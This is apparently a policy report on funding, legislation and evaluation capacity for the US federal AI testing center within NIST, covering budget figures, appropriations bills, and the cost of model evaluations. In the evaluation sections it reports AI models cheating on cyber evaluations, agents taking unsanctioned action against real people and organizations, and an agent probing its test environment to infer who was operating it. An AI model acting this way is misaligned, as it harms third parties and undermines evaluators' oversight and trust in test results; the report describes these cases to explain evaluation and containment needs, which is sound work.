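Trump's request for FY2027, which NIST sent to Congress in April 2026, would cut NIST's budget by $993.2 million, or 54%, to $853.9 million. Two-thirds of the cut, $663.2 million, comes from removing projects that members of Congress add and the President does not request. Most of the rest comes from ending federal support for a $175 million network of centers that advise small manufacturers. NIST's laboratories would lose $114.7 million, or 14%.

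Against that background, the Center is the one exception. Its $16.053 million is the only program increase anywhere in NIST's budget. The main cuts to STRS programs, measured after adjusting for inflation, are these:

- $52.9 million from basic and applied measurement science
- $29.5 million from quantum science
- $20.4 million from biotechnology
- $9.9 million from research on fire and disasters
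- $9.0 million from the neutron research center

With four smaller cuts, they total $145.1 million. Canceling the Center's entire increase would have offset only about a ninth of the other programs' losses.

The request's cuts include $4.5 million from NIST's cybersecurity and privacy program and a third of NIST's biotechnology funding, both in subjects close to the Center's work. If the Center's evaluators depend on colleagues in those laboratories for advice or facilities, the cuts would offset part of the Center's own funding increase. The effect might be limited, because the request keeps every staff position in both programs and instead cuts contracts, grants, equipment and supplies.

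Gates and Szakal list quantum science and biotechnology among the investments that NIST would "protect", but the request would cut both. Quantum science would return to its FY2025 level of $62.0 million after one year at $90.0 million. Biotechnology would drop to $38.0 million, below its FY2025 level of $41.1 million. Of NIST's three critical and emerging technologies, only AI would receive more than in either of the two previous years.

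NIST would spend about $11 million of the Center's increase on rapid testing of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security risks. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". This aim is more political than that of the rapid testing, and people could reasonably disagree about how to measure it.

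The request would also add 34 positions to NIST's AI work, raising the total from 93 to 127. NIST counts the new positions as only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because it assumes they will be vacant a quarter of the time. They include evaluation scientists, two senior specialists in cyber offense, and standards, computing and administrative staff.

NIST told Congress that with the increase, it would publish eight reports on rapid tests of frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029. Without it, NIST would publish four in 2027 and five a year by 2029. These targets date from the spring, and the Center has since stopped publishing its test results, so Congress might approve the money and still have no published reports to count.

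### Why the sources disagree about the Center's budget

Official documents list the Center's current funding as either $10 million or $11 million, and the President's request as either $27 million or $28 million. Almost all of the difference between documents comes from what each figure includes.

Congress's FY2026 explanatory statement allows up to $10 million for the Center, but NIST's budget submission lists the Center's "existing base" as $11 million. NIST also lists $56.0 million for all AI work, $1 million above the $55 million minimum in the statement. NIST may have put an extra $1 million into AI and given it to the Center, which would explain both differences.

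For the request, the sum starts from NIST's base:

$11.0 million + $16.053 million = $27.053 million

NIST and the House Science Committee both round this to $27 million. Gates and Szakal start from the same $11.0 million but add $17.0 million, which is the increase in NIST's entire AI line, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. The extra $0.947 million is an adjustment for higher pay, benefits and prices across all of NIST's AI work:

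$11.0 million + $16.053 million + $0.947 million = $28.0 million

The Center has about a fifth of the AI line, so its proportional share of the adjustment would be about $0.19 million, bringing the request to roughly $27.2 million. The $27 million figure is therefore the better one, and $28 million is probably about $0.8 million too high. The request would be about two and a half times NIST's base figure for the Center.

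The $27 million total consists of the Center's existing base of $11 million and an increase of $11 million for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The House Science Committee's paper confuses the two $11 million amounts, describing the increase as including "a base of $11 million".

Authorized amounts are a separate category. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that the House Science Committee advanced in June would authorize $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

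### The House and Senate bills for FY2027

The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The committee promoted the bill as an investment in emerging technologies, including AI. The bill gives STRS $1,000.0 million but reserves $274.6 million of that for members' projects. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats pointed out that the remaining $725.4 million for laboratories is $119 million below FY2026 and $4 million below the President's request.

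House appropriators did almost the same thing a year earlier, matching the President's figure for the laboratories and adding projects on top of it. The final FY2026 act then gave the laboratories about $137 million more than the House had proposed. The House figure for FY2027 may be just as far from the final amount.

Reports of the House total again differ because only some include members' projects. Gates and Szakal list $1,299.8 million for NIST with those projects and $1,025.2 million without them. The lower figure agrees with *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026), which gives about $1 billion, a cut of $160 million.

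The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) specifies exact amounts for NIST's two manufacturing programs but none for AI or the Center. It also prohibits NIST from using the projects' money for any other purpose. A set-aside for the Center would go in the report that accompanies the bill, the House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), so the totals alone don't show whether the committee supports the President's increase.

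Raising the Center's funding from $11 million to $27 million would leave less for NIST's other laboratory programs. If the House's $725.4 million for laboratory programs became law, the others would have 14.2% less than in FY2026 with the Center at $11 million, and 16.2% less with the Center at $27 million. The additional two percentage points are small, but they would fall on programs already facing a large cut. If total laboratory funding stayed at the FY2026 level, the same increase for the Center would reduce the other programs' funding by 1.9%.

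The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text much later, on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. A notice on the bill called it a draft for the committee and its staff "in preparation for markup", and it had no number yet. It therefore has less standing than the House bill, which a committee had debated, amended and approved.

The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST. It gives no figure for the Center and does not separate laboratory money from members' projects. NIST's FY2026 budget without projects was $1,183.9 million, so the $1.1 billion is a cut of about 7% if it contains no projects, and a far deeper cut to NIST's own programs if it contains several hundred million dollars' worth.

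As in the House, any amount for the Center would appear in the document accompanying the bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. In one sentence of the introduction, the committee supports AI research at NIST, the National Science Foundation and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, along with quantum science and weather research. That sentence is consistent with either $10 million or $27 million for the Center.

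House and Senate negotiators set the final amount. They can choose one chamber's figure, split the difference or set a figure that neither proposed. They usually leave a committee's instructions in effect unless the final statement changes them, so a sentence about the Center in either document could remain in effect because nobody objected to it.

### The position in early December 2026

The Center is still operating at its FY2026 rate under a stopgap law that runs out on December 11. Congress is in a lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. The University of Washington reported in an update that appropriators hoped to finish the remaining FY2027 bills before the session ended. To finish the bill that funds NIST, they would have to reconcile a House bill from May with a Senate draft less than a month old.

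The alternative is another CR, and the White House has drawn up a list of anomalies for one that would last until March 31, 2027. Unless an anomaly covers the Center, its funding would stay at about the present rate for the first 182 days of the fiscal year. A proportional share for that period would be $5.5 million on NIST's $11 million base, compared with $13.5 million under the President's request.

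Congress could still approve the full increase in the spring, but the Center would have trouble using it as planned. In estimating 25 full-time equivalents, NIST assumed that the average new position would be filled for three-quarters of the year. Even if all 34 people started on April 1, they would provide only 17 full-time equivalents by the end of September. NIST would first have to advertise many of the jobs, choose among the applicants and wait for background checks, so much of the salary money would probably carry over into FY2028.

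Democrats will take control of Congress in January. Any appropriations bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and the new majorities will have to introduce their own bills, which Trump will still have to sign.

The Center may be in a better position than most of NIST, since the President, who must sign the bill, requested its increase. House Democratic appropriators have drawn attention to the $119 million cut to NIST's laboratories, and restoring that money would make it easier to fund the Center without taking from other programs. But they have less reason to support the administration's stated purpose for part of the money, promoting AI that protects "American values", and they could attach conditions to it.

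They may also want more control over how the administration spends the money they approve. When the FY2026 bills came out, Senator Patty Murray, the committee's senior Democrat, said that passing them would help ensure that "Congress, not President Trump and Russ Vought", the White House budget director, decided where taxpayers' money went. Murray is now in line to lead the Senate committee that will write NIST's next bill. If she applies that principle to the Center, she could seek a binding minimum for its funding instead of the current maximum.

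## Authorized amounts and permanent legal status

Whatever amount the negotiators choose for FY2027 will go to the Center, which no statute establishes. Several members of Congress have written authorization bills that would establish it in law, set its duties, and make it easier to hire experts. Most of the bills would also authorize between $10 million and $100 million a year.

### Why the Center can spend money without a founding law

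Federal law allows an agency to spend an appropriation only for the purposes Congress set. The STRS account pays for NIST's research in general, and in 2020 Congress added AI to the agency's permanent duties. Under Section 22A of the NIST Act, NIST must develop ways to measure AI systems and support voluntary standards for them. The Secretary of Commerce can assign that work to an office of any name, and Biden's Secretary and Trump's both did so without a vote in Congress.

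A House rule lets members object to an appropriation that no law has authorized, but the House usually waives it. In 2024 the Congressional Budget Office counted more than $500 billion in appropriations for programs whose authorizations had expired. The rule has little bearing on the Center today because the Center's set-aside is in the explanatory statement, not in the bill. If appropriators wrote a binding minimum for the Center into the bill, a member might object that no law authorizes the Center. A founding statute would remove that objection.

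Such a statute would mainly prevent the Secretary from closing the Center without going back to Congress. It could also do things the Secretary can't, such as lift federal pay limits or exempt companies' confidential information from public-records requests, but it would not supply any money.

### Four proposals

Representative Jay Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) has a Senate counterpart, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February 2026. Representative Ted Lieu and Obernolte introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516) in April. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much wider draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, often called the framework.

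| Proposal | Authorized for the Center | Experts on special pay | Expires after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, FY2027–FY2032 | up to 15 at the Center | 5 years | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026 |
| S. 3952 | no sum | up to 30 across NIST, until 2035 | no expiry | introduced; a Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024 |
| H.R. 8516 | $10 million, FY2027 only | up to 15 across NIST, for two more years | 6 years | introduced; referred to seven House committees |
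| Framework draft | $100 million a year, FY2027–FY2029 | no limit | 3 years | discussion draft; sponsors introduced part of it in July 2026 |

S. 3952, the only bill that would make the Center permanent, is also the only one that does not specify a funding amount. H.R. 9363 authorizes money through FY2032, but if it became law in December 2026, its provisions on the Center would expire in December 2031, less than three months into that fiscal year.

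The bills also differ on whether the Center should concentrate on testing or on standards, the question that divided Obernolte and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. H.R. 9363 puts testing first. The Center's director would have to evaluate American and foreign frontier models and set up voluntary agreements with developers. Those agreements could cover classified evaluations as well as the unclassified ones in the Center's present mandate. The director would also take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. According to the House Science Committee, members added work in committee on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their outputs, and assessments of AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

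S. 3952 gives the Center the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. The Center's 17 functions include supporting adversarial tests of AI systems, but also work on watermarks, fraud, hardware supply chains and a list of occupations that need more trained workers. Much of the testing would take place in a separate program that NIST would run with the Department of Energy. H.R. 8516 lists evaluations only as something the Center's activities "may include", and NIST would not have to set up the Center unless Congress provided the money.

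The framework draft would give the Center 27 duties. The Center would license private auditors to check frontier developers' safety practices, discipline auditors who break the rules, and refer possible violations to the Attorney General. The other three bills, by contrast, state that they give the Center no new enforcement authority.

### The $100 million figure

In November 2026, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* that the framework would provide $100 million a year for the Center from 2027 to 2029. The June draft authorizes that amount for each of those three fiscal years, and the money would not expire.

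The draft would authorize funding but not provide it. Congress could still appropriate $10 million a year or nothing. Cybersecurity Dive mistakenly reported in June that the bill would "give the center a $300 million budget".

The $100 million would have to pay for the Center's oversight of auditors and its handling of developers' reports on safety incidents, as well as testing. The Center could charge auditors and the largest developers fees to recover these costs.

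The figure may change before any vote. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill is based on one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised version but not its full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

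Obernolte also offered an amendment at the committee's June markup to put $100 million a year into H.R. 9363, then withdrew it. He called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" for the Center's responsibilities but, Roll Call reports, acknowledged that it was not yet possible to know how much the Center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, also favored a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill.

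In July Obernolte repeated at a hearing that the Center would need "closer to $100 million a year". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios agreed the Center could use more resources, without endorsing an amount. It also reports that Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would have supported the amendment. The $100 million figure has supporters in both parties, but none has published an estimate showing how they arrived at it.

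### What Congress provided after earlier authorizations

Congress has authorized large sums for NIST twice in recent years, and both times it later appropriated much less. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized amounts for NIST's laboratories that rose by 7% a year. The table compares those amounts with what Congress appropriated for the laboratories, in millions of dollars and excluding members' projects.

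| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Shortfall | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,047.6 | 857.2 | 190.4 | 82% |
| 2025 | 1,120.9 | 857.2 | 263.7 | 76% |
| 2026 | 1,199.4 | 843.9 | 355.5 | 70% |
| 2027 (House bill) | 1,283.4 | 725.4 | 558.0 | 57% |

The gap grew every year because the authorized amounts kept rising and the appropriations did not. In another part of the same act, Congress directly appropriated about $50 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research, so the Commerce Department didn't have to wait for a yearly bill to get that money. NIST's laboratories depended on yearly bills and still haven't received much of the money the act authorized for them.

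The record on AI is similar. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress authorized $64.0 million for NIST's AI work in FY2021, rising to $93.7 million in FY2025. NIST's AI budget line in FY2025 was $51.0 million, or 54% of the authorized amount. NIST later recalculated that line, but the change probably doesn't explain the $42.7 million gap. The 2020 act authorized no sum for FY2026, yet NIST's AI line rose to $56.0 million that year.

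These figures show that an authorized sum is a poor forecast of appropriations, though authorizations may still have an effect, since Congress might have given NIST even less without them. If Congress gave the Center between 54% and 82% of the $20 million in H.R. 9363, the Center would get between $11 million and $16 million. NIST already lists $11 million as the Center's base. The same shares of $100 million would be $54 million to $82 million, but those amounts are unlikely because appropriators would have to raise the Center's funding at least fivefold in one step.

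### Would a statute protect the Center?

Supporters of a statute can argue that it would keep the Center in place when administrations change. A Secretary could now close the Center or give it entirely different duties. The Center survived the change of President in 2025 without a statute, but a later Secretary may be less interested in keeping it.

A statute would protect the Center's existence better than its work. Under H.R. 9363, the Secretary would still choose the director and decide how many people to hire. Congress could also keep the law but stop funding the Center. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute to advise its members on science. It ended the office's funding in 1995, and the office closed that year, although Congress never repealed the law.

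Most of the bills would also offer only temporary protection. If the framework became law in December 2026, its provisions on the Center would expire in December 2029, 11 months after the next President takes office. H.R. 9363 would last until late 2031. When the provisions expired, the Center would return to its present position unless Congress renewed them.

The case for new hiring powers is stronger, because the Secretary can't lift pay limits alone. Kratsios told the House committee in July that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the Center needs to attract them for "tours of duty" in government. NIST can already hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the Vice President, roughly $290,000 a year. Those 15 places are for all of NIST, and the power is due to expire in August 2027.

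H.R. 9363 would give the Center 15 expert positions of its own. In the pre-markup text, however, the limit applies to everyone hired "under this subsection", which also covers the Center's ordinary staff. Read literally, that would cap the Center's appointments at 15, fewer than the 34 positions in the President's request. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant this, and the committee later adopted a substitute text with technical changes. Obernolte also offered an amendment to remove the limit on experts but withdrew it because the right number was not yet clear.

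Congress could fix the hiring problem without establishing the Center by law. A sentence in another bill could extend or enlarge NIST's existing hiring power, as separate provisions of S. 3952 and H.R. 8516 would do. But that power is of limited use without money. Fifteen experts at the maximum salary would cost about $4.4 million a year before benefits, around 40% of the Center's $11 million base.

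A statute might also help the Center compete for appropriations. NIST's past authorizations give little reason to expect Congress to appropriate the full amount, but if the law listed the Center's duties, its supporters could point to required work that a cut would prevent. H.R. 9363, H.R. 8516 and the framework would also require a yearly report to Congress that includes the Center's budget. That would be an improvement, since official documents now give budget figures that differ by $1 million.

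A low authorized amount could become a ceiling on the Center's funding. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 is about $7 million less than the President requested for FY2027, and the $10 million in H.R. 8516 is less than NIST's present base for the Center. Congress can legally appropriate more than it has authorized, but House members could object under the same rule that covers unauthorized spending. Appropriators looking for savings could also cite the lower number as Congress's view of what the Center needs. Babin's promise to revisit the amount before a floor vote is therefore important.

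### The bargain over state laws

The framework draft offers the Center more money than any other proposal, but its conditions are the most controversial. It would preempt, or override, state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Civil society organizations, AI safety advocates, labor groups and Democrats in Congress opposed this, while Republicans complained that the draft's regulations could hold back innovation. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Any of these objections could stop a bill that contains the Center's budget, though none of them concerns the budget itself.

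The FRONTIER Act would preempt less. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline favors the states more, since it would let any state law stand if it is more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That may win over Democrats, but it offers less to technology companies that want one set of rules. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that at a December 1 panel, the head of a technology trade group said its aim was a "harmonized national approach", while a Republican state legislator from Utah objected even to a three-year limit on state laws.

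H.R. 9363 avoids most of this dispute because it leaves state AI laws in place. It would only stop governments, including states, from regulating companies based on information those companies share with the Center. That makes it the safer way to give the Center a legal basis, but it authorizes much less money.

Neither bill has much time left to pass. Obernolte hopes to pass the wider bill before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti. Rep. Zoe Lofgren hopes the House will take up the committee's AI bills, including H.R. 9363, before the current Congress ends, according to her office. Otherwise, the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a House where Democrats will hold at least 259 seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

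## What evaluation capacity consists of and what it costs

Evaluation capacity is the number, depth and speed of the evaluations an office can carry out. Congress can pay for much of what this requires, including staff, computers, test environments and secure rooms. It can't buy early access to an unreleased American model, which depends on the company's consent, or change a company's release date.

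| Part of capacity | What limits it at the Center |
|---|---|
| Technical staff | federal pay, a hiring freeze, a citizenship requirement |
| Computing | money, and enough machines to run large open-weight models |
| Test environments and human baselines | months of specialists' work, which a new model can make obsolete |
| Secure facilities and clearances | accredited rooms, slow background checks |
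| Access before release | companies' consent |
| Time | companies' release dates |

More of one part of evaluation capacity does little to make up for a shortage of another. For example, an office with plenty of computing power but no hacking specialists can run other people's benchmarks but not much else.

### One evaluation from start to finish

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Center's British counterpart, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network that testers build for a model to attack). AISI has released enough detail about the test to show what the money pays for.

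Evaluators first have to obtain the model in a suitable form. AISI tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra that lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help. This step mostly takes time from staff and lawyers. Evaluators can download an open-weight model without negotiating, but they need machines powerful enough to run it.

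Evaluations also need realistic tasks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) says the institute started with public "capture the flag" challenges, which are short hacking puzzles. These were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network, so AISI began building its own cyber ranges.

AISI's cyber range Zero Energy took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the American company SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The range imitates a company with separate corporate, management and research networks, software that guards each machine, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI planted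 no route through these defenses and told the models only to take administrative control of the research systems.

A human baseline, meaning how long the task takes a skilled person, makes the result easier to interpret. AISI estimated that people would need about 20 hours to complete an earlier 32-step range. Measuring a baseline costs more than estimating one, because several experts have to attempt the whole task.

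Evaluators then connect the model to tools and decide how much computing each attempt may use. They usually measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes and that companies charge for. AISI has found repeatedly that larger computing budgets raise success rates, so a test that stops early can make a model look weaker than it is.

The attempts themselves cost very little. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 attempts, and its median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429.

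Staff then have to find out how the model got its result. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, explains that evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router also let the models appear to be connecting from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Evaluators who counted successes without examining the runs could easily miss such a fault.

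Finally, they write up the findings and have them reviewed. The table gives a rough price for each step. IFP estimates that a technical employee at the Center would cost about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, and the table uses that rate for labor. AISI's labor costs may be quite different.

| Step | Main expense | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the model | staff and lawyers' time | no published figure |
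| Build the range | five months of specialists' time | $146,000 for each person |
| Measure a 20-hour baseline | experts' time | $3,400 for each expert |
| Run the model 12 times | tokens | $2,000 |
| Examine the runs for two weeks | evaluators' time | $13,500 for each person |
| Write and review the report for two weeks | evaluators' time | $13,500 for each person |

At $350,000 a year, an employee costs $168 an hour, which is also the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run. The money spent on one builder's five months of work would pay for about 870 such runs, and Zero Energy needed more than one builder. Building a range costs much more than running a model on it because people have to design, assemble, secure and check every part of the network by hand, while a run on a finished range needs only a model and a budget for tokens.

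The price of a run also varies widely between models. According to AISI figures reported by The Decoder, a range test of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the Opus price, 1,000 attempts would cost about $85,000, less than 1% of the Center's $11 million base. IFP's model of the Center's costs sets computing at 8% of the budget for staff and overhead, and outside contracts at 10%.

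Some evaluations take far more labor. AISI did not measure how much the two OpenAI models would help a human attacker. To do so, it would have had to recruit people, give some of them a model, and compare their work with that of the rest. A biology study of this kind may also need laboratory space and safety staff.

Test environments also become outdated as models improve. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. Evaluators can still use the range to measure weaker models and compare costs, but they can no longer use it to tell which of the strongest models is better at hacking. IFP assumes that most evaluations can run for years before they need major updates, so the Center could hire many engineers at the start and move them to other work later. At least in cybersecurity, an evaluation office should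 probably treat building new test environments as a permanent expense.

### What one position costs

The FY2027 request would add $16.053 million and 34 positions to the Center, or about $472,000 per position. For FY2026, NIST lists $56 million and 82 full-time equivalents for its whole AI program, or about $683,000 per full-time equivalent. At that higher rate, the $10 million set-aside would support about 15 people, and the $11 million base would support about 16.

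Most of this money does not go to the staff. The average salary for the 34 positions is about $146,000, and benefits at the rate in the request bring it to $199,000. NIST would divide the increase as follows:

| Use of the $16.053 million | Amount (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $5.08 | 32% |
| Research and development contracts | $2.96 | 18% |
| Other services, from companies and federal agencies | $2.71 | 17% |
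| Equipment and its maintenance | $2.17 | 14% |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | $1.92 | 12% |
| Grants | $0.83 | 5% |
| Supplies, travel and other costs | $0.38 | 2% |

There is no separate line for computing. NIST could buy machines as equipment or rent them as a service, so the amount could be anywhere from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million.

NIST's first-year budget also understates the cost of staff, because it covers only 25 full-time equivalents, at about $642,000 each. If all 34 people worked a full year at the same pay, their pay and benefits would rise from $5.1 million to $6.8 million. Unless Congress added money, NIST would have to take the extra $1.7 million from contracts, equipment and other items.

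The $683,000 average is probably too high for the Center because it covers every AI project at NIST, including grants and contracts unrelated to testing models. IFP's $350,000 is a better guide to what an additional evaluator costs, and at that rate $11 million would support about 31 people. But IFP assumes one high salary for everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, and it budgets separately for computing and contracts. The Center's base pays for roughly 16 to 31 people, depending on how much it spends on things other than staff.

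The 34 new jobs indicate what NIST thinks the Center lacks. Five are for AI evaluation scientists, two for senior specialists in cyber offense, and nine for AI research scientists and research engineers. Two are for physical scientists, but no job title mentions biology or chemistry, even though the Center has a team for both. The Center may intend to get that expertise from other laboratories or through contracts.

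### Headcount and the losses of 2025

The Center had more than two dozen employees in February 2025, when its first director left and it was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Its budget of about $10 million a year came to at most $400,000 per employee, far closer to IFP's figure than to NIST's average. Later changes are hard to track because NIST's budget request gives staff numbers only for the AI program as a whole. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times the Center's staff.

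The Center has six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, frontier assessment, and partnerships. A staff of 30 would average five people per team, and a staff of 16 fewer than three, before setting aside managers and support staff. The resignation of one cybersecurity specialist could delay every evaluation in that field.

Axios (2025) confirmed that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees in March 2025, 42 of them in the offices that ran its semiconductor program, and no technical staff. These cuts were much smaller than those expected in February, when Axios' *Scoop: NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. The AI Safety Institute was so new that many of its staff were still on probation, and it might not have survived losing them.

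NIST lost far more people over the rest of the year. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, used federal personnel data to show that the agency shrank by 17% in 2025, compared with about 10% for the whole federal civilian workforce. More than 700 people left. Only about 80 took the administration's offer of several months' pay in return for resigning, and NIST completed no formal layoffs. Most of the losses therefore came from ordinary resignations, retirements, and firings like those in March.

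In October, during the shutdown, the Commerce Department also sent layoff notices to employees, including some at NIST, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump firings could derail AI action plan* (2025). The White House budget office put the department-wide total at about 600, while a department official put it at about 440. A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs, and Zhang reports that the stopgap law ending the shutdown then blocked them too.

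None of this shows how many people the Center itself lost. It probably fared better than NIST as a whole, since NIST added AI positions while cutting others. But the Center uses NIST's lawyers, contracting officers and recruiters, and the heaviest losses across the federal science agencies were in administration and program management. New evaluators and range builders can't start work until these staff process their hiring papers or sign their contracts.

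Evaluation capacity also relies on colleagues in related fields, such as computer security. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the head of one group in NIST's computer security division left in 2025, along with roughly ten others in the division. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told the outlet that NIST would lose institutional knowledge that "will not be easy to replace".

### Pay and hiring

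In the FY2027 request, NIST prices 31 of the 34 new positions at either $143,913 or $169,279 a year, and the three administrative ones at $77,771. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. IFP expects the Center to need that much for a typical technical employee and more for senior researchers and team leaders. Leading AI companies have advertised research engineering jobs with base salaries above $300,000, not including equity.

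NIST can pay up to about $290,000 in each of its 15 special expert posts. IFP points to two other ways around the ordinary pay limit: senior scientific posts with their own pay scale, and appointments outside the normal civil service rules. NIST did not price any of the Center's 34 new positions at these higher rates. Paying five of the senior specialists the $290,000 maximum would add about $600,000 a year to the cost, before benefits. A $16 million increase would cover that, but the money would be hard to find in the present budget.

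Hiring rules, as well as pay, make it harder for CAISSI to recruit. It requires staff to be American citizens and to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The citizenship rule is understandable in an office that works with intelligence agencies, but it excludes many of the foreign-born researchers who work for American AI companies and universities.

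The Center may still recruit well for its size. According to Transformer, it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. People like him accept lower pay because they consider the work important or want experience in government. Relying on such motives makes it easier to fill a handful of posts than several dozen.

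As of September 30, 2026, the day before FY2027 began, all six of the Center's teams were listed as "not hiring at this time". NIST may be waiting for its appropriation, or the 2025 hiring freeze may still apply. Zhang described the freeze as indefinite in February 2026, and found that new hires at the science agencies in 2025 amounted to no more than 2% of their staff. Scientists can still join the applied systems team temporarily through a research fellowship, which takes applications in February and August.

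If Congress passed an increase in December, the Center would therefore have no vacancies to fill. It could spend some of the money sooner on contracts, but its own staff would have to write the specifications and supervise the contractors.

### Buildings, secure rooms and containment

NIST's main campuses are old. In 2023 a committee of the National Academies found that more than 60% of the agency's facilities did not meet the Commerce Department's standards for acceptable condition. Gates and Szakal list $128.0 million for maintaining and repairing buildings in FY2026 and $87.8 million in the FY2027 request. Yearly operating costs would take up $53.8 million of the FY2027 amount, leaving $34 million for everything else, including heating and ventilation, roofs, elevators and fire safety.

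The condition of buildings matters less to the Center than to most of NIST. Its staff work in offices in downtown San Francisco and Washington and need fast connections and computing more than precision laboratories. A poor building could still delay an evaluation that required chemistry or biology lab work.

Security requirements limit capacity more directly. Evaluators who handle classified information need clearances and accredited rooms, and a background investigation for a high-level clearance can take many months. The Center's current mandate covers unclassified evaluations, which avoids some of these requirements but also rules out some tests. None of the building projects that Gates and Szakal list is a secure facility for AI testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centers such as MIT's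 Lincoln Laboratory for classified assessments, because they already have secure facilities and technical staff.

Even an unclassified evaluation needs a secure environment, because the model may attack real targets. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. In an earlier experiment, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out that it was running at AISI, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. By October AISI had strengthened its security but said work remained. If the Center tests models of similar ability, it needs engineers to contain them, which would raise the cost of every evaluation without increasing the number of evaluations.

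### Duties assigned without matching money

In July 2025, a month after Lutnick gave the Center its six duties, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks. They include evaluations for national security, research on securing AI systems, voluntary standards, coordination between agencies and analysis of global competition. Six months later, Congress again set aside up to $10 million for the Center. Divided evenly, the Center's $11 million base would provide about $647,000 per task, less than the average cost of one full-time equivalent in NIST's AI program.

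IFP estimated in May 2026 what the work would cost if the Center did all of it. It grouped the Action Plan's tasks with Lutnick's duties:

| Work | Estimated yearly cost (millions) |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 |
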